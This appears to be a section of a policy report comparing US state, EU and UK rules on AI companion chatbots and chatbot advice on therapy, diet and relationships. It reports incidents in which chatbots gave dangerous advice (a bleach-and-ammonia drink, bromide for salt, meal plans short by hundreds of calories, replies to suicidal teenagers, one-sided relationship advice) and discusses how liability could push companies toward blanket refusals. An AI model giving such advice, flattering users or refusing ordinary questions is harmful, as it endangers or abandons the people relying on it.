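State laws on AI companion chatbots have spread quickly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states that had enacted them by mid-2026, although it names only 11. All the laws require notices that the chatbot is AI and referrals to crisis services, and those in Washington and Georgia also cover eating disorders. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws do not take effect until July 2027, according to WashU Law, so it is too early to know whether such laws reduce harm.

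In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on chatbots and minors and sent it to the governor (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). The bill would require age verification and ban features that simulate emotional relationships with minors (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*).

### Therapy and other licensed advice

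In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for some other support, but not to make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that answers a question about a marriage is probably not covered.

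A law like Illinois's might have kept the upgraded Tessa off a charity's website. It could also deter charities from offering a scripted program like the original Tessa, which had shown some benefit in a randomised trial. Dechert (2026) groups Illinois with Nevada and Tennessee, which have passed similarly narrow restrictions.

A New York bill, S7263, which covers many professions, would let people sue when a chatbot gives substantive advice that only a licensed professional may lawfully give. A disclaimer would not protect the company. Liability would fall on whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not on a developer that only licenses its model to them (Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*). OpenAI would still be responsible for ChatGPT because it operates the product.

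If New York's bill S07263 had been law, Winters could have sued in the state over the diagnosis of dysautonomia. Suing over a bad meal plan would be harder, because New York certifies dietitians but lets other people give nutrition advice. The bill has not passed, and it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 (LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025)).

### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation in a way likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a companion chatbot that exploits lonely teenagers, but it is unlikely to apply to a meal planner that miscounts calories.

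The Act's heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes on a fixed list, such as hiring, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to the National Law Review. The delay makes little difference to ordinary diet and relationship advice, because neither is on the list.

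In February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to order Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator was concerned about minors and emotionally fragile people, and found that the app had no real age check. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Privacy law let the regulator act quickly, long before most countries had rules for chatbots, but it doesn't regulate the quality of a chatbot's advice.

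Britain's Online Safety Act was written for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act also covers chatbots that users can share with one another and AI tools that search several websites. Services covered by the Act must protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot that only talks to one user and doesn't search the web mostly falls outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced plans to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but these wouldn't cover poor diet advice to adults because it isn't illegal.

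### The main incidents under the strictest companion law

Washington's law is among the broadest companion chatbot laws. The table below shows how it would apply if each incident had happened there in 2027, assuming that ChatGPT and Tessa count as companion chatbots.

| Incident | Would the law apply to the advice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket bot's bleach and ammonia drink | No | The bot has no continuing relationship with the customer |
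| Tessa's weight-loss advice | Partly | It requires a referral but may allow the advice |
| Bromide in place of table salt | No | The man was not trying to injure himself |
| Meal plans with 500 fewer calories than stated | No | The law has no rule on accuracy |
| Winters's missed embolism and Bowen Wan's reduced epilepsy medicine | No | Neither wanted to harm themselves |
| One-sided advice to an adult about a partner | No | The rules on isolation protect only minors |
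| Sewell Setzer's and Adam Raine's suicidal messages | Yes | It requires detection and a crisis referral |

In most of the cases not covered, the company would only have to remind users that they were talking to AI. Nearly all these people already knew that, and in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, an AI label did not make advice less influential.

General consumer protection laws could apply to any row of the table, but only if the company misled people or treated them unfairly. They do not specify what a supermarket must test before it puts a recipe bot online.

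### Whether to regulate diet and relationship advice

The case for more rules is strongest where users cannot protect themselves, as when a meal plan gives the wrong total. A legal duty to test for common dangers would also cover failures that have never been in the news, and apply to small deployers as well as OpenAI.

The main argument against penalising harmful answers is that a company can comply by refusing to answer. Suppose it earns five cents from each answer about diet, and one answer in a million leads to a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $1 per answer, so the company loses money by answering, even if most users benefit. These figures are invented, but any rule that penalises harmful answers and ignores refusals encourages companies to refuse, which hurts people who have nobody else to ask.

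Vague rules make this worse, because companies will avoid anything that might break them. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* calls for clear requirements on concrete product features and a defence for companies that comply in good faith. Companies also object to rules that differ by state. A December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal funding from states with burdensome AI laws, but it lacks the force of an act of Congress, as JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out.

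It is hard to imagine a law that specifies how often a chatbot should disagree with someone seeking relationship advice, and a government that tried to write one would be interfering in private conversations. Requiring large developers to publish the results of sycophancy tests would be less intrusive.

Meal plans are easier to regulate because their calorie totals can be checked. US rules already treat a packaged food's label as false if the food contains over 20% more calories than the label states. Legislators could set a similar limit, for both excesses and shortfalls, on products that sell or advertise meal planning, and companies could meet it without turning any users away. Gemini's plans for the six women with polycystic ovary syndrome would have failed because they contained about 34% less energy than stated.
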